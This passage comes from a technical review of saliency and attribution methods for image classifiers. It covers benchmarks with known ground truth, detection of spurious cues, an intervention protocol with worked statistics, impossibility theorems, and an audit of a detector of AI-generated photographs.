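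Part of the problem may remain however many masks are used, because raw RISE gives positive values to irrelevant regions. Suppose the mean score is 0.6 when a pixel in the correct photograph is visible and 0.5 when any other pixel is. Even without sampling error, the correct photograph's share of the map is 0.6/(0.6 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.29, barely above the 0.25 of an even map. Subtracting the mean score of 0.5 from every run raises that share to 1. If Rao and colleagues scored the raw maps, their test penalised RISE partly for its scale.

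Plain gradients were nearly perfect on DiFull, since the gradient is exactly zero wherever there is no connection. On an ordinary network that saw the whole grid, their positive values were almost as likely to fall outside the correct photograph as inside it. Passing DiFull is therefore weak evidence for a method, because the test can only identify wrong marks outside the connected photograph.

The ordinary grid also showed how much Grad-CAM gains from the layer it uses. When Rao and colleagues applied gradient times input and integrated gradients to the last layer, both located the class about as well as Grad-CAM. When they blurred the maps heavily, integrated gradients at the pixels even located the class better than Grad-CAM on VGG11.

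### Networks with hand-set weights

Setting the weights by hand removes the doubt about what a network has learned. Zhang and colleagues built a 17-layer network that finds the most common of several colours in an image. It recognises a target colour at one pixel by computing

max(0, I_R + I_G + I_B − 2)

where each I is 1 if the pixel's red, green or blue value matches the target and 0 otherwise. The result is 1 only if all three match. Adding up the results counts the pixels of that colour, so every such pixel matters equally and the correct map is known exactly. DeepSHAP, a gradient-based relative of SHAP, found the right pixels but gave some of them positive values and others negative ones, even when they were neighbours with similar colours.

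Zhang and colleagues also added channels that respond unpredictably to any colour outside the design, much as a trained network may respond to an unfamiliar fill. They found that this made pixel-altering faithfulness tests unreliable. Because they knew the correct map, they could tell that the errors came from the tests.

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of small networks that each isolate one behaviour. The inputs are short lists of numbers, not images. The table gives the mean squared error of each method's scores for three of the networks. In the "conflict" network, some inputs cancel the effect of others. Shapley sampling averages an input's effect over many random orders in which the inputs are added.

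| Method | AND | OR | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.094 | 3.287 | 0.175 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 |
| LIME | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.179 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.055 |

When one input cancels another, the hidden unit's output and slope are both zero, and the gradient methods give neither input any credit. Shapley sampling also tests each input without the one that cancels it, which may be why it did best. The correct scores still depend on a convention, because Lee and colleagues derived them by setting inputs to a reference value, usually zero.

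These networks also exposed a software error. DeepLIFT should give no importance to inputs that can't affect the prediction, but the version in Captum, a widely used library, had an error of 62.9 on a network with such inputs. The error fell to 0.000 after Lee and colleagues computed the explanation for the logits and applied the normalisation step from the original paper. On an ordinary trained network, a strange map could have come from the network itself rather than the software.

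Results from hand-built networks may not carry over to trained ones. On the conflict task, all three gradient methods did better on a trained network, with errors of 0.06 to 0.11. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the conflict over many units, so fewer gradients vanish completely.

For images, XAI-Units uses trained networks and pictures of shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. When the backgrounds carried no information about the class, gradient times input placed 96% of its map inside the shape for a convolutional network and 71% for a vision transformer. When some shapes appeared more often on certain backgrounds, these figures fell to 50% and 58%, so the maps responded to a change in the training data. But nobody knows how much these networks used the background, so the 29% outside the shape for the transformer could come from an error in the method or from the network's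 actual use of the background. The image tests did not include Grad-CAM, RISE or occlusion.

### Shapes on crowded backgrounds

In a benchmark from May 2026, Domeniconi and colleagues placed circles, squares and triangles, each filled or empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes share the same backgrounds, so the background can't help, and the networks were about 99% accurate. The answer key marks every pixel of the shape. To score a map, Domeniconi and colleagues compute its cosine similarity to the key:

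similarity = (L · K) / (‖L‖ ‖K‖)

where L is the map and K is the key, both written as lists of pixel values.

High accuracy shows that the networks used at least part of the shape, but not necessarily all of it. A corner may be enough to rule out a circle, for example. A map that evenly marks half of the shape has a similarity of 0.71 to the key, and so does a map that evenly marks the whole shape plus an equal area of background. If the network used only that half, the first map is perfect and the second covers four times the area it should, but both get the same score.

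The benchmark is mainly meant to show which evaluation scores can be trusted when there is no key. Domeniconi and colleagues made maps with ten methods on four networks and measured how closely each evaluation score correlated with the similarity. They repeated the comparison with the FunnyBirds scores. Average Drop had the weakest correlation on both datasets. ARCC, a new score that replaces 1 − Average Drop with ROAD in the ADCC formula, had the strongest correlation on the shapes.

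On FunnyBirds, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well. ARCC gives higher scores to compact maps, and the shapes are often small, so its lead on the shapes may not hold when the evidence covers much of an image. The ten methods included LIME and several relatives of Grad-CAM, but not RISE or standard Grad-CAM.

### Cues that nobody suspects

Someone debugging a classifier usually doesn't know where to look, unlike the researchers who run these benchmarks. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether maps reveal a spurious cue that the user does not suspect. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images of other classes and measured how often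 the prediction switched to the cue's class. They counted a network as reliant if more than 85% of predictions switched and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

They then compared maps by structural similarity. On hand X-rays with the tag, the reliant network's plain gradient map scored 0.65 against an ideal map that marked only the tag, and the normal network's scored 0.56 even though that network did not rely on the tag. For the dog photographs, the normal network's maps were closer to the ideal (0.76) than the reliant network's (0.71). A user who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the network relied on it.

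On hand X-rays without the tag, the maps from the two networks had a similarity of only 0.37. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps did not reveal the cue, but the maps did differ, since 0.37 is a weak similarity on their own scale. However, maps from two separately trained networks may differ for many reasons, and a user normally has no clean network to compare with. The methods performed poorly on the blurred background even when its presence was known.

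In one study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. For a network that relied on a spurious cue, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. Telling participants about possible spurious cues did not lower the SmoothGrad rating further. The maps may have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the network. Only participants who had been told about the cues and used TCAV, which tests a network's sensitivity to a concept that the user names, gave a median rating of 2.

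*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may help to detect unknown cues. More recent evidence supports the pessimistic view, at least for gradient methods. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The network trained on the first version clearly used the watermark. Its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class.

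Clark and colleagues measured how strongly each map marked the watermark's area relative to the whole image. For all five methods, including integrated gradients and LRP, whether the watermark was present in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in this measure, while whether it had indicated the class during training explained at most 3%. An edge detector that ignored the network produced similar maps.

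Some of these marks may reflect real sensitivity. The network that had never seen a watermark did slightly worse when half of the test images had one, so the watermark affected its scores. But the maps could not show whether a watermark had only disturbed a network or the network had learned to use it as a shortcut. Clark and colleagues therefore question a well-known success from 2019, in which LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, because the map might have highlighted the watermark even if the network had not learned to use it.

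Neither Adebayo and colleagues nor Clark and colleagues tested Grad-CAM or occlusion. Occlusion should be less prone to this error, because hiding a watermark that a network ignores leaves the score about the same, apart from the effect of the fill. An experiment with several levels of reliance would be a better test than a comparison of two extremes. *Hide and Seek* (2026) uses such a design for explanations based on concepts. It plants a coloured block in 0%, 10% and so on up to 100% of each class's training images, trains a network at each level and measures reliance by

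accuracy gap = accuracy without the block − accuracy with the block at the training rate

As the gap becomes more negative, an explanation should give less weight to the real content of the images. PCBM, an existing method, gave it more weight on photographs of faces, with a correlation of −0.84.

Other recent work looks for patterns across many maps. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) totals the maps by type of image segment, which can reveal a cue whose position varies between images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) looks for regions whose importance is statistically linked to an attribute such as a patient's sex, which people may be unable to see in an X-ray. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups maps to separate several such regions.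 The last two methods can locate an unknown region, but only after the user names the attribute.

*UNBOX* (2026) needs no such list and no training data. It generates images that the classifier labels with high confidence and collects words that describe them. These words can name backgrounds or accompanying objects that nobody had thought to check. The evidence for these cues comes from selected examples, so each cue still needs testing on real photographs.

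## Confirming a suspected region by direct intervention

Whether a map or a list of words suggests the cue, the way to find out if a classifier relies on it is to change the cue and run the classifier again. Suppose the Grad-CAM maps of a dozen tractors all highlight the maker's badge on the bonnet. The classifier may be recognising tractors by the badge, and these steps test the idea:

1. Write down the cue and the expected effect before looking at new results. Here, covering the badge should change the label "tractor" more often than covering something else of the same size.
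2. Collect new photographs that show the badge and that the classifier labels "tractor". Leave out the dozen that suggested the idea.
3. Cover the badge in each photograph, with a mask that reaches slightly beyond its edges. Record the label and the logit.
4. Go back to the original photograph, cover an area of the same size and shape elsewhere with the same fill, and record both again.
5. Paste the badge into photographs of cars and lorries, and paste an equally large piece of plain bodywork into separate copies of them. Count how many of each become "tractor".
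6. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with a different kind of fill.

Step 3 tests whether the badge is necessary, and step 5 tests whether adding it is enough to produce the label. Step 4 shows how often any patch of that size would have changed the label.

The test needs new photographs because a search through many regions will almost always find one that changes the label. If an arbitrary patch changes the label 9% of the time and someone tries 50 patches on one photograph, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.91⁵⁰, or 99%, assuming the patches act independently. The photograph used in the search therefore can't show that the patch found there matters more than an arbitrary one.

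In step 4, a control area next to the badge is stricter than a random one, because it shows whether covering any part of the bonnet would have had the same effect. Covering the badge could easily have more effect than covering a random area, which may be empty sky. Poor edits can also spoil the comparison, so Wang and Lu discard those that fail to remove the cue, change much else in the picture or leave conspicuous traces.

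### A worked example with 200 photographs

Suppose the classifier labels 200 new photographs "tractor", and the two masks have these effects:

| | Control mask changes the label | Control mask does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badge mask changes the label | 14 | 110 | 124 |
| Badge mask does not | 4 | 72 | 76 |

Covering the badge changes the label in 124 photographs (62%), and covering the control area changes it in 18 (9%), a difference of 53 percentage points. Each photograph went through both tests, so the evidence lies in the photographs where only one mask changed the label. If b of them flipped only under the badge mask, c flipped only under the control mask, and n is the total number of photographs, the 95% interval for the difference is approximately

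(b − c)/n ± 1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With b = 110, c = 4 and n = 200, this gives 0.53 ± 0.075, or about 45 to 61 percentage points. If the badge mattered no more than the control area, the 114 photographs would split roughly evenly, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 110 to 4 would be less than 10⁻²⁷.

Most real results are less clear. With b = 12 and c = 6, the difference would be 3 points and the interval would run from about −1 to 7, so 200 photographs would not be enough to tell whether the badge matters. Someone who tests five cues should widen the intervals, for example by replacing 1.96 with 2.58, because at least one of five ordinary 95% intervals has a fair chance of excluding zero by luck. Ten frames from one video are not independent, so they should count as one group.

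In the 72 photographs that kept their label under both masks, the classifier may not use the badge, or other evidence, such as the large rear wheels, may be enough without it. If covering the badge lowers the "tractor" logit by 4 on average in these photographs and covering the control area lowers it by 0.5, the badge contributes even though the label doesn't change. If neither mask lowers the logit, the badge may still be redundant evidence, and the next test is to cover the badge and the wheels together. The experiment would show that the "tractor" label often depends on the badge, but not that the badge alone is enough to produce it.

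### Moving a cue between images

Swapping a cue between two real images tests its removal and addition at once, and needs no artificial fill. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* did this with chest X-rays. Saliency maps had highlighted text and left and right markers, which differed between the datasets. The researchers paired images from patients with and without COVID-19, swapped the text markers within each pair, and measured the change in the predicted log odds of COVID-19. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size.

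A control of this kind gives a p-value for a single image:

p = (1 + number of random patches with at least as large an effect) / (1 + number of random patches)

If 7 of the 1,000 patches have at least as large an effect as the marker, p is 8/1,001, or 0.008. The marker's effect is therefore unusually large for that image, but finding out how often the marker matters requires a count over many images. Random patches may also be a weak control for a text marker, because few of them have such bright, sharp edges. A marker with different text would be a stricter control.

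The saliency maps also highlighted the shoulders, which tended to touch the upper border in the COVID-19 images and sit slightly lower in the others. The classifier may be using the shoulders' position rather than their appearance. Masking the shoulders removes both cues, so testing the effect of position requires moving them.

*RoentMod*, published in 2026, adds a synthetic sign of disease to a real chest X-ray that has none, then measures how the classifier's predictions for each disease change. If adding one disease raises the prediction for another, the classifier may be using the first as a shortcut for predicting the second. The researchers first discarded edits that readers had judged unrealistic or that had introduced an unintended disease. They also compared the predictions with how often radiologists saw the diseases together in the edited images, since a rise may be correct if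 the edit added both diseases.

These tests should change the pixels and not the matching cells deep inside the network. Wang and Lu ran a classifier on an image with a cue and on a matched image without it. At one layer at a time, they copied the cells at the cue's location from the second run into the first, and measured how much of the cue's effect this undid:

share undone = (S with the cue − S after copying) / (S with the cue − S without the cue)

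In tests on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, with backgrounds and accompanying objects as cues, this share eventually fell to a low value and stayed there in 86–93% of cases, typically from 57–66% of the way through the network. By then the cue's effect no longer depended on the cells at its original location. This is another reason to treat a last-layer Grad-CAM map as a hypothesis.

### A theorem about attribution values

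Mathematical guarantees for an attribution method don't always make such experiments unnecessary. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that a method can have two common guarantees, completeness and linearity, and still leave a user no better off than guessing. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the image's score and the score of a starting image (or the average score of several). It is linear if, whenever the score is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the value it would have if its function were the whole model. The theorem covers Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which satisfy both conditions, but not plain gradients, Grad-CAM or RISE, which do not.

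A classifier with a single pixel shows the problem. Suppose the pixel has a brightness of 0.5, the starting image is black, and the score is 0 for black and 1 at the current brightness. Three different models fit this description:

- The score rises steadily, so brightening the pixel raises it.
- The score climbs to 2 at a brightness of 0.25 and is falling by 0.5, so brightening the pixel lowers it.
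- The score reaches 1 at a brightness of 0.25 and stays there, so brightening the pixel does nothing.

A complete method must give the pixel a value of 1 in all three cases, because the score is 1 higher than for black. So the user can't tell from this value whether the score will rise, fall or stay the same. Linearity extends the problem to images with many pixels, because a pixel whose contribution is added to the rest gets the same value as it would alone.

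The theorem treats the user's question as a choice between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the image. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the second hypothesis when it is true, and specificity is the chance of keeping the first when that one is true, both for the least favourable model. For any rule that uses only the values of a complete and linear method,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

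A coin toss does equally well, with 0.5 for each. The proof shows that a flexible enough family of models contains a model with any given combination of behaviour near the image and attribution value. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough.

This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of handwritten digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10. They tested whether the maps could predict if raising a pixel's value would raise the output, and if changing the pixel would affect the output much. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to chance, as did plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover. However, each test changed one pixel by at most 10% of its range, so the experiment is weak evidence about how well the maps rank whole regions.

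The theorem also assumes that the starting image lies outside the range of changes being studied, so it doesn't directly apply when someone uses a black starting image to ask what happens when a pixel turns black. In the single-pixel example, the value of 1 equals the drop in score that turning the pixel black would cause in all three models. With many pixels, interactions such as A × B can still make the value differ from the effect of hiding one region.

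Running the model repeatedly avoids the problem because it measures the behaviour in question. Suppose a user wants to know whether changing one pixel by up to δ can change the score by at least ε, and the score never changes faster than L times the change in the pixel. The user tries n random changes and looks for any effect. This test never reports an effect that doesn't exist, and its sensitivity is

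1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five runs detect the effect 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels that can vary separately. For a ten-pixel watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes about 20,000 runs. The badge experiment needs far fewer because it tests one specific change to the whole badge, with one run per mask for each photograph.

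### Maps from models that perform alike

The result of an experiment on one network may not hold for another equally accurate network. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that a complete ranking of strongly correlated features can't be both faithful and stable. The proof depends on the Rashomon property, roughly that equally good models can rely on different features. Parts of a photograph are often strongly correlated, so image classifiers likely have the same problem.

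Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, measured how far such maps disagree. They kept the weights of six pretrained networks fixed and trained a small network on top of each, ten times, to predict 25 people's ratings of how authentic 1,367 AI-generated images looked. The best models' predictions correlated with the ratings at about 0.63, roughly 80% of the maximum that the noise in the ratings allowed. The table gives the correlations between maps.

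| Method | Same network, retrained top | Different networks |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.78–0.99 | Weak to moderate |
| LIME | 0.76–0.88 | Low |
| Occlusion with squares of 3, 17 and 65 pixels | Not measured | Near zero, except 0.35 between VGG16 and VGG19 |

The high correlations in the middle column are weaker evidence of stability than they appear, because only the small network on top changed. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, found an average correlation of 0.52 between maps from accurate models that differed in their random seed. Those inputs were not images, but the result suggests that maps can be much less stable when the seed affects more of the network.

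Accurate maps of these networks should differ, because the networks used partly different information. After Re Depaolini and Hasson accounted for ratings of image quality, the two VGG networks' predictions had almost no correlation with authenticity, while the other four networks' predictions still had correlations of 0.15 to 0.24. Averaging the predictions of all 60 models also raised the correlation with the ratings to 0.73, from 0.64 for the best network, and averaging helps this much only when models make different errors. Noise probably explains some of the disagreement between maps too, especially in the occlusion maps, which included squares only 3 pixels wide.

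Re Depaolini and Hasson also found no significant link between how consistent an image's map was across retraining and the size of the prediction error. They conclude that such maps are weak evidence about the cues people use. For anyone investigating a classifier, this means running the removal test on the exact network in use and repeating it after retraining.

### An audit of a detector of AI-made photographs

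Online marketplaces approve some refunds based on customers' photographs, which AI can now forge at almost no cost. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for such forgeries and tests whether maps can serve as evidence for its decisions. The dataset contained 169,751 real review photographs and 16,776 images from ten generators.

Their first detector had an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. When they re-encoded the generated test images in WebP, the format of the real ones, the score fell to 0.7254. The drop showed that the detector had largely learned to tell file formats apart. No single region would have revealed this, because compression affects the whole picture.

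Retraining on generated images in the new format didn't solve the problem. The second detector learned to recognise the researchers' re-encoding, and gave generated images in their original format a median 0.0004 probability of being AI-made. Passing both real and generated images through the same final encoding worked much better. The third detector scored 0.892 on files in their original formats, although changing the compression could still reverse its classification of a third of the images in a balanced test.

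Kuturin and colleagues then compared 17 kinds of map for the third detector with a random map. They ran a deletion test, blurring the deleted parts, and averaged the drop in the detector's score. The test images were 200 real photographs with an AI-edited part and 60 fully generated images. The table gives each map's advantage over the random one, with 95% intervals for the edited photographs.

| Map | Edited photographs | Generated images | Seconds per map |
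|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | +0.177 (0.148 to 0.208) | +0.106 | 15 |
| Occlusion | +0.176 (0.139 to 0.220) | +0.113 | 45 |
| Attention rollout | +0.159 (0.126 to 0.197) | +0.078 | 2.2 |
| Integrated gradients | +0.119 (0.088 to 0.158) | +0.069 | 1.0 |
| Grad-CAM | +0.006 (−0.034 to 0.053) | −0.042 | 0.14 |
| Blob at the centre | +0.037 (−0.055 to 0.098) | −0.058 | 0.04 |

Twelve of the 17 maps beat the random map on edited photographs and eight did so on generated images, far more than chance would produce. RISE and occlusion did best, but RISE took over 100 times as long as Grad-CAM and occlusion over 300 times as long. Grad-CAM was no better than random on the edited photographs and worse than random on the generated images. Its use of a single weight per channel can't fully explain this, because LayerCAM, which uses a separate gradient for each cell, had no clear advantage either.

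The intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because the 200 edited photographs came from a set of 368 that shows only 217 different scenes. In another test, treating each scene as one observation widened the intervals by 5% to 64%. Even if the intervals here were 64% wider, all twelve maps would still beat the random one on edited photographs, though one only just. A bigger concern is that this test used only blur, which was also used to make the occlusion maps. Kuturin and colleagues acknowledge that this favours occlusion.

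The results also depended on the detector. The second detector had classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no map did better than the random one on them. Its score was almost constant, so blurring one region rather than another made little difference. The third detector flagged 75 of the 200 edited photographs, so there were more detections to explain using the maps.

On the second detector, Kuturin and colleagues also tried replacing regions with the average colour instead of blur. The estimated advantage changed from negative to positive for all three superpixel methods, in one case from −0.755 to +2.359. But every interval included zero with both fills, and the positive averages came mostly from a few photographs. The method that reached +2.359 did better than random on only 53 of 120 photographs. Kuturin and colleagues did not test the third detector with a second fill. The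 reversal is a good reason to do so, but it doesn't show that either fill favours these methods.

Only 5 of RISE's 200 maps for the edited photographs contained any positive values, so a program that displays only positive evidence would show the other 195 as blank. Kuturin and colleagues explain that RISE has no positive evidence to average when the detector calls a photograph real, but the detector flagged 75 of the photographs, so this doesn't account for all the blank maps. The others may result from how raw RISE handles negative logits. Suppose the average logit is −3 when an important region is visible and −5 when it is hidden. RISE gives that region −3 and an irrelevant one −4, which ranks them correctly but leaves the whole map negative. Subtracting the mean score of −4 changes the values to 1 and 0.

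The map that did best in the blurring test was not the best at finding the edit. The highest point of an edge detector's map, made without using the AI detector, fell inside the edited area in 65% of photographs, compared with 60.5% for occlusion and 56% for the central blob. Neither the edge map nor the blob beat random in the blurring test. The outline of the edit is also an unreliable standard for scoring maps. For edits by one generator, typically about a third of the changed area lay outside the region it was asked to change, so a map could lose points for correctly marking evidence there.

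If a ranking beats a random map, it carries some information about the detector, but that doesn't show that the detector flagged a particular photograph because of the edit. Each edited photograph comes with its original, so the same photographs would allow a direct test. Of the 368 edits, the detector flags 142. One could restore the original pixels in the edited area of each flagged photograph and count how many verdicts change to "real". As a control, one could restore an equal area elsewhere in the photograph. Where an edit spills beyond the requested outline, the restored area would have to include the spillover. Inpainting would be a poor substitute for the original pixels because, as Kuturin and colleagues point out, a generator would add the same traces that the detector detects.
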